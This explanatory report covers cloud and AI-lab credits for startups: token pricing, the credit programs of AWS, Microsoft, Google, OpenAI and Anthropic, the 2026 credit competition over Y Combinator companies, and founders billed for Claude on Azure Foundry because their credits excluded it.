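# Cloud credits for startups and the choice of AI model

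## How startups buy AI models and what a credit is

A cloud credit is a sum that a cloud provider gives a customer to use toward the customer's bill. Cloud providers, mainly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent out computing, storage and software over the internet. They offer credits to startups to win them as customers, and AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, offer similar credits for their own models. A credit covers only some models, so a startup may get one model for free but have to pay cash for a rival model.

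The models are mostly large language models, which a lab trains on enormous quantities of text and which answer written requests with text or computer code. Almost no startup trains its own. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the lab Anthropic, said in April 2024 that leading models of the time cost close to $1 billion to train, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Startups instead buy access to models trained by other companies, in three main ways.

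### Buying from a lab, through a cloud or on rented machines

A startup can buy directly from the lab. It opens an account with, say, OpenAI or Anthropic, and its software sends requests to the lab's application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another over the internet. The model stays on servers the lab controls, so the startup never receives a copy. The startup pays according to how much text it sends and receives.

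A startup can also buy models through a cloud provider. Each of the three large providers runs a model platform, a service that gives one account access to many models: Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex AI. Google folded Vertex AI into a broader product on 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, but the old name remains common. The platforms sell the provider's own models alongside third-party models, which come from other companies. Google's catalogue has more than 200 models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash uses Bedrock to access the models behind its voice assistant. For a startup whose servers and data are already with AWS, the attraction is largely convenience, since it can use the models through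 its existing account and pay for them on the same invoice. Most startups are in a similar position. FTC staff cite a survey by Engine, an advocacy group for startups, in which no company hosted its own infrastructure.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, for anyone to download. A startup can load such an open-weight model onto machines rented from a cloud provider. It then pays for machine time at the same rate whether the machines are busy or idle. The startup also has to keep the service running and add capacity as it gains customers.

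A model usually has the same list price whether a startup buys it from the lab that made it or from a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card that took effect on 31 August, lists the same standard worldwide price for almost every Claude model on Anthropic's own API, Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached Bedrock in June 2026 at OpenAI's direct prices, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, followed on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). When list prices are the same, a credit that works with only some sellers can easily determine where a startup buys.

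These routes sometimes overlap. For instance, a startup can use Anthropic's own service through AWS or Microsoft and be invoiced in "Claude Consumption Units" worth one cent each. This matters because a credit's rules often depend on which company's service does the billing.

### From a request to a bill

Sellers charge for hosted models by the token, a short piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. They set separate prices for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model produces.

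An imaginary startup sells a product that answers emails for online shops. A shopper asks where a parcel is. The startup's server assembles a prompt from its standing instructions to the model, the shop's delivery policy, the earlier messages and the new question. It sends the prompt to the model seller's API, along with the name of the model it wants and a key that identifies the startup's account. The seller's servers run the model and return a reply, which the startup's product passes to the shopper. The seller counts the tokens in the prompt and the reply and charges the startup's account for them.

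Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on public sale, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. A request with a 3,000-token prompt (roughly 2,250 words) and a 500-token reply therefore costs 4.4 cents, with 2.4 cents for the input and 2 cents for the output. At 10,000 such requests a day, the startup would owe $440 a day, or $13,200 over a 30-day month. The table compares this with the cost of the same traffic on three other Claude models, at the prices on Anthropic's August rate card.

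| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of one request | Cost of 300,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 4.4 cents | $13,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | 2.75 cents | $8,250 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 | 1.1 cents | $3,300 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | 0.55 cents | $1,650 |

Careful engineering lowers these costs. With Fable 5.2, cached input, which is text the seller has kept from an earlier request, costs only $0.20 per million tokens. If 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens were the same instructions every time, the request would cost about 2.8 cents, not counting the initial charge for storing the instructions. Anthropic also halves the price of many Claude models for batch processing, in which the customer submits requests in bulk and waits for the answers. That would suit a nightly summary better than a reply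 to a shopper.

How a startup pays depends on the seller. With a new OpenAI API account, the startup buys a balance in advance, each request lowers it, and OpenAI uses any free credits before the money the startup paid, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*. On Bedrock, model use appears on the same bill as the startup's servers, databases and storage. AWS automatically applies any credits in the account to that bill until they run out or expire.

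### The three large providers

In its July 2025 decision, *Cloud services market investigation*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) estimated the three providers' market shares in the UK and the European Economic Area for 2024. The CMA published the shares only as ranges. AWS and Microsoft each held 30–40% of the market for infrastructure (processing, storage and other raw computing), while Google held 5–10%. In platform services, the ready-made tools customers use to build and run applications, Microsoft had 20–30%, AWS 10–20% and Google 5–10%.

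These are shares of cloud computing in general, and shares of AI model sales may be quite different. The CMA found that revenue from access to AI models was rising at all three companies but was still a relatively small part of their business, though this finding predates the AI spending of 2026. All three also develop their own models. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic.

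### The parts of a credit

A cloud credit lets a startup use a cloud provider's services for free up to a set amount, after which the startup pays. AWS Activate, Amazon's program for startups, offers $1,000 to founders who fund themselves and up to $200,000 to startups backed by an investor or accelerator that works with the program. Startups cannot exchange these credits for cash, sell them or pass them on to customers. AWS describes a credit in its legal terms as merely "a means to provide an incentive to use our Services".

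Unspent credits also expire, usually within one to two years at AWS, and AWS reserves the right to cancel them earlier.

A credit works only on the services that the provider names. Activate credits cover more than 200, including rented machines, databases and storage. Credits normally cannot pay for purchases on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for other companies' software, but the AWS terms of January 2026 make an exception for the use of third-party models on Bedrock. Google's startup credits cover Google's own models and third-party open-source ones, according to Google Cloud's *Startup Perks*. A covered model is one that a given credit will pay for.

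The provider also decides who may apply. For the larger AWS Activate package, a startup must be less than ten years old, have a working website and not have reached a Series B, typically the second large round of venture capital. If it has raised funding, its latest round must have been within the past 12 months. AWS can still turn down any application at its discretion.

AWS applies credits to all eligible charges, and a startup cannot reserve them for one service, so how much a credit affects the choice of model depends partly on the startup's other bills. Suppose the email startup has no other bills and a $200,000 credit that lasts two years and covers every model in the table. On Fable 5.2 it would use up the credit in about 15 months. On Sonnet 5 it would use $79,200 in two years and forfeit the rest. The cheaper model would therefore save no cash for the first 15 months. After that,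 Fable 5.2 would cost $13,200 a month in cash, while the credit would still cover Sonnet 5 for the remaining nine months or so. For a startup with a $10,000 credit and heavy server costs, each dollar of credit spent on a model is a dollar it must soon pay in cash for servers. Both examples are worked out from the terms of the credit and don't show what startups actually do.

Labs give token credits, which have the same parts as cloud credits but can be spent on much less. Members of Anthropic's startup program may be eligible for up to $100,000 in additional credits, which they claim through a venture capital investor. According to Anthropic's *Claude Startups* page, the credits work only on Anthropic's own API, so a startup cannot use them on AWS, Google Cloud or Azure, even to buy Claude. The lab also decides who is eligible, and Anthropic has closed the program to new applications because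 the current group is full. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* and Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), token credits last a year unless the lab sets another date, and customers cannot transfer them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also use the word "credit" for a balance that the customer has bought in advance. Only their free credits, which they call "promo" or "promotional" credits, are a subsidy that might influence a startup's choice of model.

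### Free tiers, discounts and spending commitments

Cloud providers also cut customers' bills through free tiers, which let customers use certain services at no charge within set limits, such as a monthly allowance. The CMA's *Appendix B* notes that free tiers, like credits, let customers try a service before paying for it. AWS partly combines the two by including $100 in credits for new customers in its free tier. Customers can earn more credits by completing set activities, and the credits expire 12 months after the account opens.

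A volume discount lowers the unit price as the customer buys more. It is worth most to companies with large bills, and even they still pay something for everything they use. A credit covers the full price of usage up to its limit and has no effect after that.

In a committed spend agreement, the customer promises to spend a minimum amount over a set period in return for lower prices. The CMA found that these agreements go mostly to larger customers, who can predict their needs. The discount may be modest. According to one industry guide cited by FTC staff, 6% is reasonable for a commitment of $1 million a year to AWS. The earlier *Cloud services market study final report* by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, warns that the structure of such discounts can encourage customers to keep to a single cloud. Purchases of AI models can count toward the commitment, including use of OpenAI's models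 on Bedrock at AWS.

A credit normally involves no such promise. Once the credit ends, the startup is free to switch providers, and any difficulty in switching comes from what it built while using the credit.

A credit can change which company a startup buys from without changing which model it uses. All three large clouds sell Claude, so a startup that prefers Claude and has a credit that covers it can keep using Claude and buy it from a different company. The credit may change the choice of model if it doesn't cover the startup's preferred one, or if it makes an expensive model free to use, so that a cheaper one no longer saves money. The CMA asked large customers what mattered in choosing their main cloud provider, and most rated price, including discounts and credits, as important or very important. Startups choosing a model may weigh things differently from large companies choosing a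 cloud. That leaves open when a credit changes which model a startup chooses, and whether that choice lasts once the startup is paying for itself.

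## What startups are offered and why providers pay for it

AWS, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all give credits to startups, and the amount depends heavily on who has invested in the company. A founder without investors typically starts with $5,000 or less. A startup with venture capital can get $100,000 or more from at least four of the five companies. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each began offering $500,000 in credits to every startup in one well-known accelerator.

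### The current programs

The table lists the main public offers as of late 2026. Most of the terms come from AWS's *Apply for Activate Credits*, Microsoft's guide to its startup program, Google Cloud's *Extend your runway with support that grows with you*, OpenAI's *Shape what's next* and Anthropic's startup page.

| Program | How a startup gets in | Most it can get | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
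| AWS Activate Founders | Open application for self-funded startups | $5,000 | Usually one to two years |
| AWS Activate Portfolio | Through an investor or accelerator that works with AWS | $200,000 | Usually one to two years |
| Microsoft for Startups | Open application; an investor's referral code brings a larger first award | $150,000 | Up to four years |
| Google Cloud Start tier | Open application for companies under two years old that plan to raise venture capital | $2,000 | One year |
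| Google Cloud Scale tier | Application by venture-funded companies under five years old | $200,000, or $350,000 for AI startups | Two years |
| OpenAI for Startups | Through a partner venture capital firm | Not published | One year, unless OpenAI sets another date |
| Anthropic's Claude Startups | Closed to new applications; some startups can claim credits through their investor | $100,000 | One year, unless Anthropic sets another date |

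AWS publishes conflicting amounts for its Activate credits. Its application page lists up to $5,000 for self-funded founders, while AWS lists $1,000 elsewhere. Its program overview lists a maximum of $100,000, while AWS lists $200,000 elsewhere. More than 330,000 startups have joined Activate, but members must still apply for credits. Startups that build with generative AI can ask AWS staff about further credits, but AWS doesn't state an amount.

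Microsoft used to run two separate offers. Startups with a referral from an investor began at $100,000, while anyone else new to Azure could get up to $5,000, according to Microsoft's comparison of the two. In 2026 Microsoft replaced them with a single application. It now raises a startup's credit limit in steps:

| Credit limit | What the startup must do |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | Sign up and verify the founder's identity |
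| $5,000 | Show that the startup is a registered legal entity |
| $25,000 | Use at least five Azure services for about 60 days |
| $50,000 | Use at least seven Azure services for about 60 days |
| $150,000 | Use at least ten Azure services and about $3,000 of Azure a month for about 60 days |

A startup that used $3,000 a month would take 50 months to use $150,000, close to the four years that Microsoft has advertised. InnMind, a platform for founders, listed the first step as $200 in October 2026, so that step may have shrunk since Microsoft wrote its guide. According to the same listing, most startups with an investor's referral code still skip the lower steps and begin at $100,000.

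Google's headline figure of $350,000 is hard to collect in full. In the first year, Google covers an AI startup's whole eligible bill, up to $250,000. In the second year it covers only 20%, up to $100,000, so a startup would have to run up $500,000 in charges that year and pay $400,000 of that itself to receive the maximum. A startup that used $100,000 of eligible services each year would receive $120,000 over the two years.

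The AI offer is also for startups that use, or plan to use, Google's Gemini models as a foundation of their main product, according to Google Cloud's *Our AI program is built to accelerate AI Startups*. Google's program is unusual because the choice of model affects whether a startup qualifies as well as what it can buy with the credit. Venture capital counts toward eligibility for the Scale tier, but money from angel investors (wealthy individuals), crowdfunding, government grants or friends and family does not. Startups in accelerators that work with Google can instead start with $25,000 over two years and move up once they have spent $20,000 of it, according to a Google Cloud guide for those programs.

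OpenAI has no open application for credits. Venture capital firms apply to become partners, and their portfolio companies can then receive API credits and higher usage limits, according to OpenAI's application form for investors. OpenAI has also run Grove, a small program for founders that gave each participant $50,000 in API credits. Applications for its second group closed on 12 January 2026, according to Fin's *AI credits for startups in 2026*.

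Anthropic has changed its terms more than once. In 2025 it offered startup credits only through partner investors (Anthropic, *Create with Claude today. Lead your market tomorrow*). It later let startups apply directly. In October 2026 it added a free year of Claude Team, its subscription for groups, and $1,000 in API credits (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team*). A company qualified if it was founded within the past five years or had raised money within the past two (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic надає стартапам безкоштовний рік членства в Claude Team*, in Ukrainian).

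The open route lasted only weeks in that form. By 30 October the program was full, according to the third-party guide *Claude startup credits while the cohort is full* (2026), and Anthropic turned away startups whose applications it was still reviewing. Members keep access to offers worth up to $45,000 from other companies that build on Claude, mostly for those companies' software.

Some startups can still get Claude credits without a partner investor. Participants in two startup programs at Amii, a Canadian AI institute, may be eligible for up to $30,000, according to Amii's *Claude for Startups Program*. A startup with a partner investor can get up to $100,000, compared with the $1,000 that the open route had offered.

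### The contest over Y Combinator

The largest public offers have gone to companies in Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley accelerator. An accelerator invests a small sum in young companies and coaches them in groups for a few months. Airbnb and Stripe both went through Y Combinator, which now accepts four groups a year, called batches, of about 200 companies each.

In May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told founders at a private Y Combinator event that OpenAI would give every startup in the current batch $2 million in API tokens in return for equity. The Daily Star's *Altman offers $2 million in AI credits to Y Combinator startups* put the number of startups at about 169, while the newsletter TLDR (2026) put it at 199. By those counts, the tokens were worth between $338 million and $398 million at list price.

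OpenAI structured the deal as an uncapped simple agreement for future equity, or SAFE. The holder of a SAFE pays now and receives shares later, usually when the startup next sells shares to investors. "Uncapped" means the agreement sets no maximum valuation for that conversion, so OpenAI would pay roughly the same price per share as the new investors. OpenAI's $2 million would convert into about 2% of the company if those investors valued it at $100 million, the share TLDR reported, and about 8% if they valued it at $25 million. Founders who accepted would therefore not know until the next funding round how much of the company they had given up for the tokens.

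The tokens might also be worth less than $2 million to a startup. If it would have spent only $400,000 on OpenAI's models before the credit expired, it would be giving up $2 million in shares for $400,000 of useful computing. A TechCrunch article reposted by Blizine pointed out that Y Combinator's standard deal, which comes with $500,000 in cash, already takes 7% of each company.

Some people also warned that OpenAI might study the startups and copy their best ideas. The TechCrunch article largely dismissed this argument because OpenAI could do the same to startups that pay for its models, and Altman, a former head of Y Combinator, has access to every batch anyway. A stake in a startup might also give OpenAI more reason to want it to succeed.

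Anthropic responded at about the same time by raising its credits for Y Combinator companies from $30,000 to $500,000, without asking for equity. Within weeks OpenAI had changed its offer to match, with $500,000 in free credits and an optional $1.5 million more in return for shares. The Wall Street Journal reported both moves in July, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power* summarised its report. A longer summary in Chinese, *美AI巨头为抢客户大打价格战* (2026) by the technology desk of the news site ifeng (凤凰网科技), attributes Anthropic's figures to a company spokesperson and OpenAI's revised offer to unnamed people familiar with it.

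The same reporting estimates that the two labs could give away up to $800 million in credits over a year. Four batches of 200 make 800 companies, and each could receive $500,000 from both labs:

800 companies × $500,000 × 2 labs = $800 million

This is an upper limit because it assumes that every company accepts both offers and values the tokens at list price, which is more than they cost the labs to supply. It leaves out the optional credits. If every company took OpenAI's further $1.5 million, that would add $1.2 billion.

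At least one startup has taken credits from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Touchmark, which Y Combinator accepted in May, received a total of $1 million worth from the two companies before its batch formally began.

Cloud providers also sometimes offer startups more than their published terms. A Google spokesperson told the Journal that some startups get up to $500,000 in cloud credits, early access to Gemini models and, occasionally, time with Google DeepMind's engineers.

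### What a provider gets for its money

Providers hope that some of the startups will become large customers. A young company costs little to win because it has little software to rewrite and small bills to subsidise, and its bills can grow very quickly if it succeeds. Francis deSouza, a Google Cloud executive, described the startups it was courting as the "next generation of companies coming up" in *It isn't your imagination Google Cloud is flooding the zone*, a TechCrunch article reposted by BusinessGhana. The article suggested that signing future giants early could be worth more than competing for today's largest AI companies, many of which already have deals with Google's rivals.

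Anthropic has given a different reason for its program, though both motives could be real. In its October announcement, it argued that most people will benefit from AI through companies that build on the models, which makes working with founders central to its mission.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab gives a startup a $500,000 credit, the startup uses half of it before it expires, and running the models costs the lab 40% of list price. The startup receives tokens with a list price of $250,000, which cost the lab $100,000 to provide. If one in four such startups stays as a paying customer, the lab has spent $400,000 for each one it keeps. To break even, it must earn $400,000 in margin (revenue minus the cost of serving the customer) from each.

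In general, if *C* is the size of the credit, *u* the share of it that startups use, *k* the lab's cost as a share of list price and *s* the share of startups that stay, then:

margin needed from each startup that stays = *C* × *u* × *k* ÷ *s*

The lab earns a margin of 1 − *k* on each dollar from a customer who pays list price, which is 60 cents in the example. Each startup that stays must therefore buy about $667,000 of tokens for the lab to break even. The next table shows how much this amount changes when one assumption changes.

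| Share of credit used | Cost as share of list price | Startups that stay | Margin needed from each | Purchases needed at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 1 in 4 | $400,000 | $667,000 |
| 100% | 40% | 1 in 4 | $800,000 | $1,333,000 |
| 50% | 20% | 1 in 4 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 50% | 40% | 1 in 10 | $1,000,000 | $1,667,000 |

The imaginary email startup would be a poor investment on these terms. Its $13,200 monthly bill for Claude Fable 5.2 would yield $7,920 a month in margin, so the lab would need more than four years to earn back $400,000. If the startup's traffic grew tenfold, that would take about five months. A lab that gives credits to hundreds of startups is therefore betting mainly on the few that grow fast, much as a venture capital firm does.

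This calculation also overstates the credit's benefit to the lab, because some startups would have bought its models without any credit. If half of those that stayed would have come anyway, the credit brought in only one startup in eight, and each of these would have to yield $800,000. The lab would also have given away tokens that the startups that would have come anyway would have paid for.

This would explain several eligibility rules, although the providers don't explain them this way. Google turns away startups that have already received more than $5,000 in its credits, and Microsoft's old open offer was only for startups new to Azure. Both rules direct credits to companies that are not yet committed customers. Requiring a venture capital investor probably helps too, since investors pick companies they expect to grow.

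Microsoft's credit steps limit what it spends on startups that never get going, because only startups already using Azure heavily get the large credits. The steps also reward startups for building their product on more Azure services, each of which they would have to replace if they left.

The offers rose so quickly in 2026 because of competition. Anthropic had taken an early lead among businesses with its coding tools, and OpenAI caught up only in March, when it released GPT-5.4 and began heavily promoting its coding tool, Codex, to startups. Cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, put pressure on both companies. The Decoder notes that the discounts came just as the two labs needed better profit margins for their planned stock market listings.

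AI labs also discounted usage through subscriptions. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that a heavy user of Anthropic's $200-a-month Claude Max plan could use $8,000 worth of tokens a month at API prices. 凤凰网科技 reported a figure of $14,000 for OpenAI's top $200 plan. Like the $800 million estimate, these figures are based on list prices, so the labs' actual costs would be lower.

### How equity changes the sum

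A lab that receives shares for its credits can profit even from a startup that stops using its models. If a startup used half of OpenAI's optional $1.5 million credit, and serving it cost 40% of list price, OpenAI would spend $300,000 for a right to $1.5 million in shares, in effect a fifth of the price other investors paid. If the startup used the whole credit, OpenAI would spend $600,000, still well below the value of the shares. This assumes that OpenAI gets shares for the full $1.5 million however much of the credit the startup uses.

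Suppose all 200 companies in a batch accept, at a total cost to OpenAI of $60 million. One of them next raises money at a valuation of $50 million, which gives OpenAI 3%, and later funding rounds reduce this to 2%. If that company were eventually worth $3 billion, OpenAI's stake would be worth $60 million, enough to cover the cost of the whole batch even if the other 199 companies failed and the successful one had moved its product to Claude.

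This is again an illustration, and it depends on at least one company in the batch becoming very valuable. OpenAI would also wait years for the money, while a paying customer brings in revenue every month. But the arrangement makes a large credit easier to justify, which may be why OpenAI offered three times as much credit with equity as without it.

### What founders gain

For a startup, the main benefit is a longer runway, the time it can operate before it runs out of cash. Suppose the email startup has $500,000 in the bank, no revenue yet, and costs of $40,000 a month, including $13,200 for the model. It would run out of money in 12.5 months. With a $500,000 token credit that lasts a year, it would pay only $26,800 a month in cash for the first 12 months and have $178,400 left when the credit expired. That would cover about 4.5 more months at full cost, for a total of about 16.5 months.

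Four extra months can matter a great deal to a company trying to win its first customers before it has to raise money again. But the startup in this example would use only $158,400 of its credit, and the remaining $341,600 would expire. A credit's face value can therefore be much higher than its value to the company that receives it.

Founders have described similar effects. OODA Loop's *AI Giants Are Handing Out Tons of Free Computing Power* reports that some early-stage founders told the Journal they would not need to raise money as soon as they had expected. Hans Ibarra, co-founder of the voice AI startup Dialogus, said that the size of the company's token discounts directly affected how large its product could grow, and that a startup without discounts would have to raise money to buy tokens. These are a few founders' accounts in a newspaper article, so they don't show how common the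 effect is.

Credits also make experiments cheap. The email startup could compare the four Claude models in the earlier price table by running the same 10,000 sample messages through each, for $880 in total. Repeating the test after every product change, say on each of 21 working days, would cost $18,480 a month, which a startup short of cash would probably not spend. With a large credit, it could run all these tests and might find that the cheapest model was good enough. Testing a rival lab's model would still take cash or a second credit.

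Many startups collect several offers. Some were offered more than $3 million in total cloud and token credits, about the size of the median US seed round (a startup's first substantial funding), according to PitchBook data cited by the Journal. Unlike seed funding, credits can't pay for staff or rent, but most don't require the startup to give up shares. Other founders have used one company's offer to get better terms from another.

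The labs encourage startups to use their credits freely. When Y Combinator's summer program began, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic advised founders on how to get the most out of their tokens. One suggestion was "loop engineering", in which an AI agent repeats a task until it reaches a set goal. Ilia Bolgov, co-founder of Touchmark, said that the credits gave his company plenty of time to use as many tokens as possible and that it would be hard to stay productive without such deals. A startup that works this way may get much more done, but it also gets used to a volume of tokens it has never had to pay for.

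Free credits can also influence some founders' choice of model. Christopher Acker, co-founder of SuperPenguin, which helps companies track their AI spending, told the Journal that he would always pick the model he had credits for, even if it was an expensive Anthropic model and the alternative was a cheap Chinese one.

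## Which models a credit will pay for

A founder who always picks the model that the credits cover, as Acker does, lets the cloud provider make part of the choice. The terms differ greatly among the three large providers. AWS credits pay for Claude and other third-party models on Bedrock. Microsoft credits pay for models that Microsoft sells itself, which include OpenAI's but not Claude. Google credits pay for Gemini and open-source models, and some startups get a small separate credit that works on Claude.

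### The rules at AWS, Microsoft and Google

AWS began letting startups use its credits for third-party models in April 2024, naming AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral AI and Stability AI. It presented the change as a way to help startups experiment, since they could now compare several labs' models without paying cash. AWS also gave companies in Y Combinator's January 2024 batch a package that included $500,000 in credits, which they could spend on these models or on AWS's own AI chips. The AWS terms of January 2026 still included the exception for third-party models, and its wording appears to cover OpenAI's models too.

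AWS also had commercial reasons. In *Amazon offers free credits for startups to use AI models including Anthropic*, the Reuters reporter Krystal Hu writes that Howard Wright, then head of AWS's startup business, hoped startups would keep choosing AWS as their "first stop". Wright also said the credits would add to the revenue of Anthropic, in which Amazon had just completed a $4 billion investment, and that AWS was "unapologetic about that".

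Microsoft's guide to using its startup credits says they pay only for the Foundry models that Azure sells directly, not those that partners sell through it. The guide lists Anthropic and Hugging Face as excluded, along with some models from Cohere, Meta and Mistral AI. Startups also cannot spend credits on Azure Marketplace, Microsoft's shop for other companies' products, which is where Azure customers get Claude.

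Whether a credit covers a model depends more on who sells the model than on who made it. OpenAI made the GPT models, but Microsoft sells them as an Azure service and lists that service among those startup credits can buy. Startups with Azure credits therefore have a reason to choose OpenAI's models over Anthropic's, although Foundry sells both.

Microsoft states in its table of program benefits that credits don't cover third-party models. But its blog post *Turn your Azure credits into startup momentum* says coverage of these models "can vary" and advises checking a model before using it.

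Google Cloud's startup credits cover only pay-as-you-go products that Google owns and built. Startups can't use them for third-party products, including those in Model Garden, the catalogue of models within Vertex AI, or for Google's own products bought by subscription, prepayment or annual licence. Google Cloud states these limits in a footnote and repeats the ban on third-party purchases in its FAQ.

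Google Cloud makes an exception for other companies' open-source models. Google doesn't explain why, but a startup that uses such a model may be paying Google only for machine time, which is Google's own product.

From May 2025, according to one version of an information sheet, Google Cloud gave every startup joining its Scale tier a separate $10,000 credit for partner models, including Anthropic's Claude and models from Mistral AI and AI21 Labs. In another version, these startups only "may qualify" for the credit, so it may not be automatic. The email startup, with its 10,000 requests a day, would use up $10,000 in about 23 days on Claude Fable 5.2, or in three months on Claude Sonnet 5. After that it would pay cash, even if it had some of its main Google credit left. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Startup Credits and Anthropic Claude (Sonnet) Costs on Vertex AI*, a founder asked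 why Google was charging for Claude while their company still had startup credits.

The table sets out the three rules.

| What the startup wants to use | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own models | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Claude | Covered | Not covered | Not covered, apart from the separate $10,000 |
| Open-weight models on the model platform | Covered if Bedrock sells them | Depends on the seller | Covered |
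| Open-weight models on rented machines | Covered as machine time | Covered as machine time | Covered as machine time |

As the last row shows, a startup can get around the rules by running any model it can download on machines that the credit pays for, whoever made the model, though it has to handle the upkeep. The rules therefore matter most for closed models such as Claude, which startups can't download.

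Suppose the email startup has a $150,000 credit that lasts one year, has no other cloud bills, and is set on using Fable 5.2, which would cost it $158,400 a year. It would pay $8,400 in cash with an AWS credit, $148,400 with a Google credit and the extra $10,000, and the full $158,400 with a Microsoft credit.

### The Claude bills on Azure

Some founders learned from their credit card statements that Microsoft's startup credits don't cover Claude. A startup using Foundry picks a model from a catalogue and deploys it. If Azure sells the model, Azure deducts the cost from the startup's credit. If the model is Claude, Azure treats the usage as a Marketplace purchase and charges the startup's card instead. Microsoft requires every startup in the program to have a card on file, partly to pay for services that credits don't cover.

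Bogdan Sevriukov, founder of the training company Comprenders, received an invoice for €999.60 this way. In January 2026 he posted a complaint, *Azure AI Foundry presents third-party AI models as native Azure services*, on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum (Sevriukov, 2026). He wrote that Foundry showed Claude alongside Microsoft's own models with no Marketplace label, no warning about credits and no request to confirm. As a first-time Azure user, he had assumed that his credits would cover Claude.

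A Microsoft moderator apologised on 27 February and said he had asked the product team for documentation stating clearly that startup credits cannot be used on Claude. But he did not accept that the charge was wrong, pointing out that Microsoft already listed Claude among its partners' models rather than those Azure sells directly.

*Startups accuse Microsoft of 'billing trap' in Azure AI Foundry* (InfoWorld, March 2026) reports that Takuya Tominaga, founder of the Tokyo startup Leach, found a charge of about $1,600 on his card. Microsoft's support staff referred him to the terms, which exclude third-party products and Marketplace purchases. When he persisted, they offered him $1,000 in credits, which he turned down, and told him to ask Anthropic for any further refund. Anthropic replied that it could not refund him because it could not see customers' usage through Foundry. Microsoft did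 not answer InfoWorld's request for comment.

Tominaga then started a petition urging Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to have the company label Marketplace models, warn startups before they deploy one, refund those affected and publicly acknowledge the problem. *Microsoft for Startups* (Tominaga, 2026) lists his own case, Sevriukov's and that of a second Japanese founder, who ran up more than ¥2 million (about $13,000) in charges in one month. At least 20 members of the startup program had signed the petition by mid-March.

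Microsoft had published the exclusion, but its own staff still got the rule wrong. In December 2025, a founder asked on the official forum what Claude Opus 4.5 cost in Foundry, and a Microsoft moderator replied that startup credits would apply until they ran out. Someone later corrected the answer, but a founder who read it before then could have used Claude believing that the credits covered it.

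In May 2026 even a Microsoft employee, Evgenii Bartenev (2026), had to ask, in *Claude usage in Microsoft Foundry is eligible for drawdown*, whether Claude counted towards a prepaid plan for AI agents. It did not, and one of the moderators who answered added that startup credits usually don't pay for Claude either. He suggested checking the "Publisher" field in Foundry's catalogue, saying that credits pay when it shows Microsoft and don't when it shows Anthropic. That works for Claude, but it is a rough guide, because credits also pay for OpenAI's GPT models.

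The largest bill described in detail came to $17,493. With Further, a startup of 13 people, moved some of its AI work to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in Foundry in February 2026. Its co-founder wrote in *$17,493 in Undisclosed Marketplace Charges with No Cost Visibility* (2026) that the company paid a first invoice of $1,078 and then removed Claude from its account. A second invoice, for $16,415, arrived in April for usage in the first half of March.

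The company had not been able to see the cost building up. Foundry's dashboard left the cost estimate blank for Claude because it tracks costs only for models that Azure sells directly. It did show about 230 million tokens, but the co-founder estimated that these should have cost a few thousand dollars at most. The co-founder attributed the difference to billions of cached tokens that the dashboard left out. Each cached token costs very little, but an AI agent that rereads the same material at every step can use a great many.

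These are founders' own accounts, though several quote invoice numbers, and Microsoft's moderators did not dispute the charges. They are enough to show that the exclusion cost several startups real money, but not how many startups in Microsoft's program it affected. The petition guesses that the true number is far higher but gives no figures.

### After Claude's general release

In June 2026 Microsoft announced the general release of Claude in Foundry, which made Claude look much more like an ordinary Azure service. Azure's data centres run the model, customers sign in with their Azure accounts, and Claude usage appears as a single line on their Azure bill. Anthropic still operates the service and is responsible for its reliability.

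Microsoft did not mention startup credits in the announcement, and the exclusion appears to remain in place. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says customers still pay for Claude through the Azure Marketplace, where Microsoft doesn't let startups spend credits. Founders have also continued to receive bills for Claude. One wrote on the same Microsoft forum that charges for September came to about ₹491,000, of which some ₹475,000 was mainly for Claude, while a large credit balance went unused. Another had ₹949,000 in credits left and an invoice for ₹70,717. Two complaints don't show how often this happens, but they are good evidence that the exclusion still applies, because Azure would not have sent these invoices if the credits had covered Claude.

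A larger company with a Microsoft Enterprise Agreement can count its use of Claude towards its Azure spending commitment, as Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported, but a startup can't use its Azure credits to pay for Claude. If the startup grows and signs a committed spend agreement, its Claude bill may begin to count towards that commitment at about the time its credits run out.

Microsoft has meanwhile added to the models that credits cover. In June it introduced seven of its own under the name MAI, for reasoning, coding, images and speech. It told startups that their credits would pay for any use of these models, since Microsoft built them and Azure sells them. Startups could now spend their credits on reasoning models from Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

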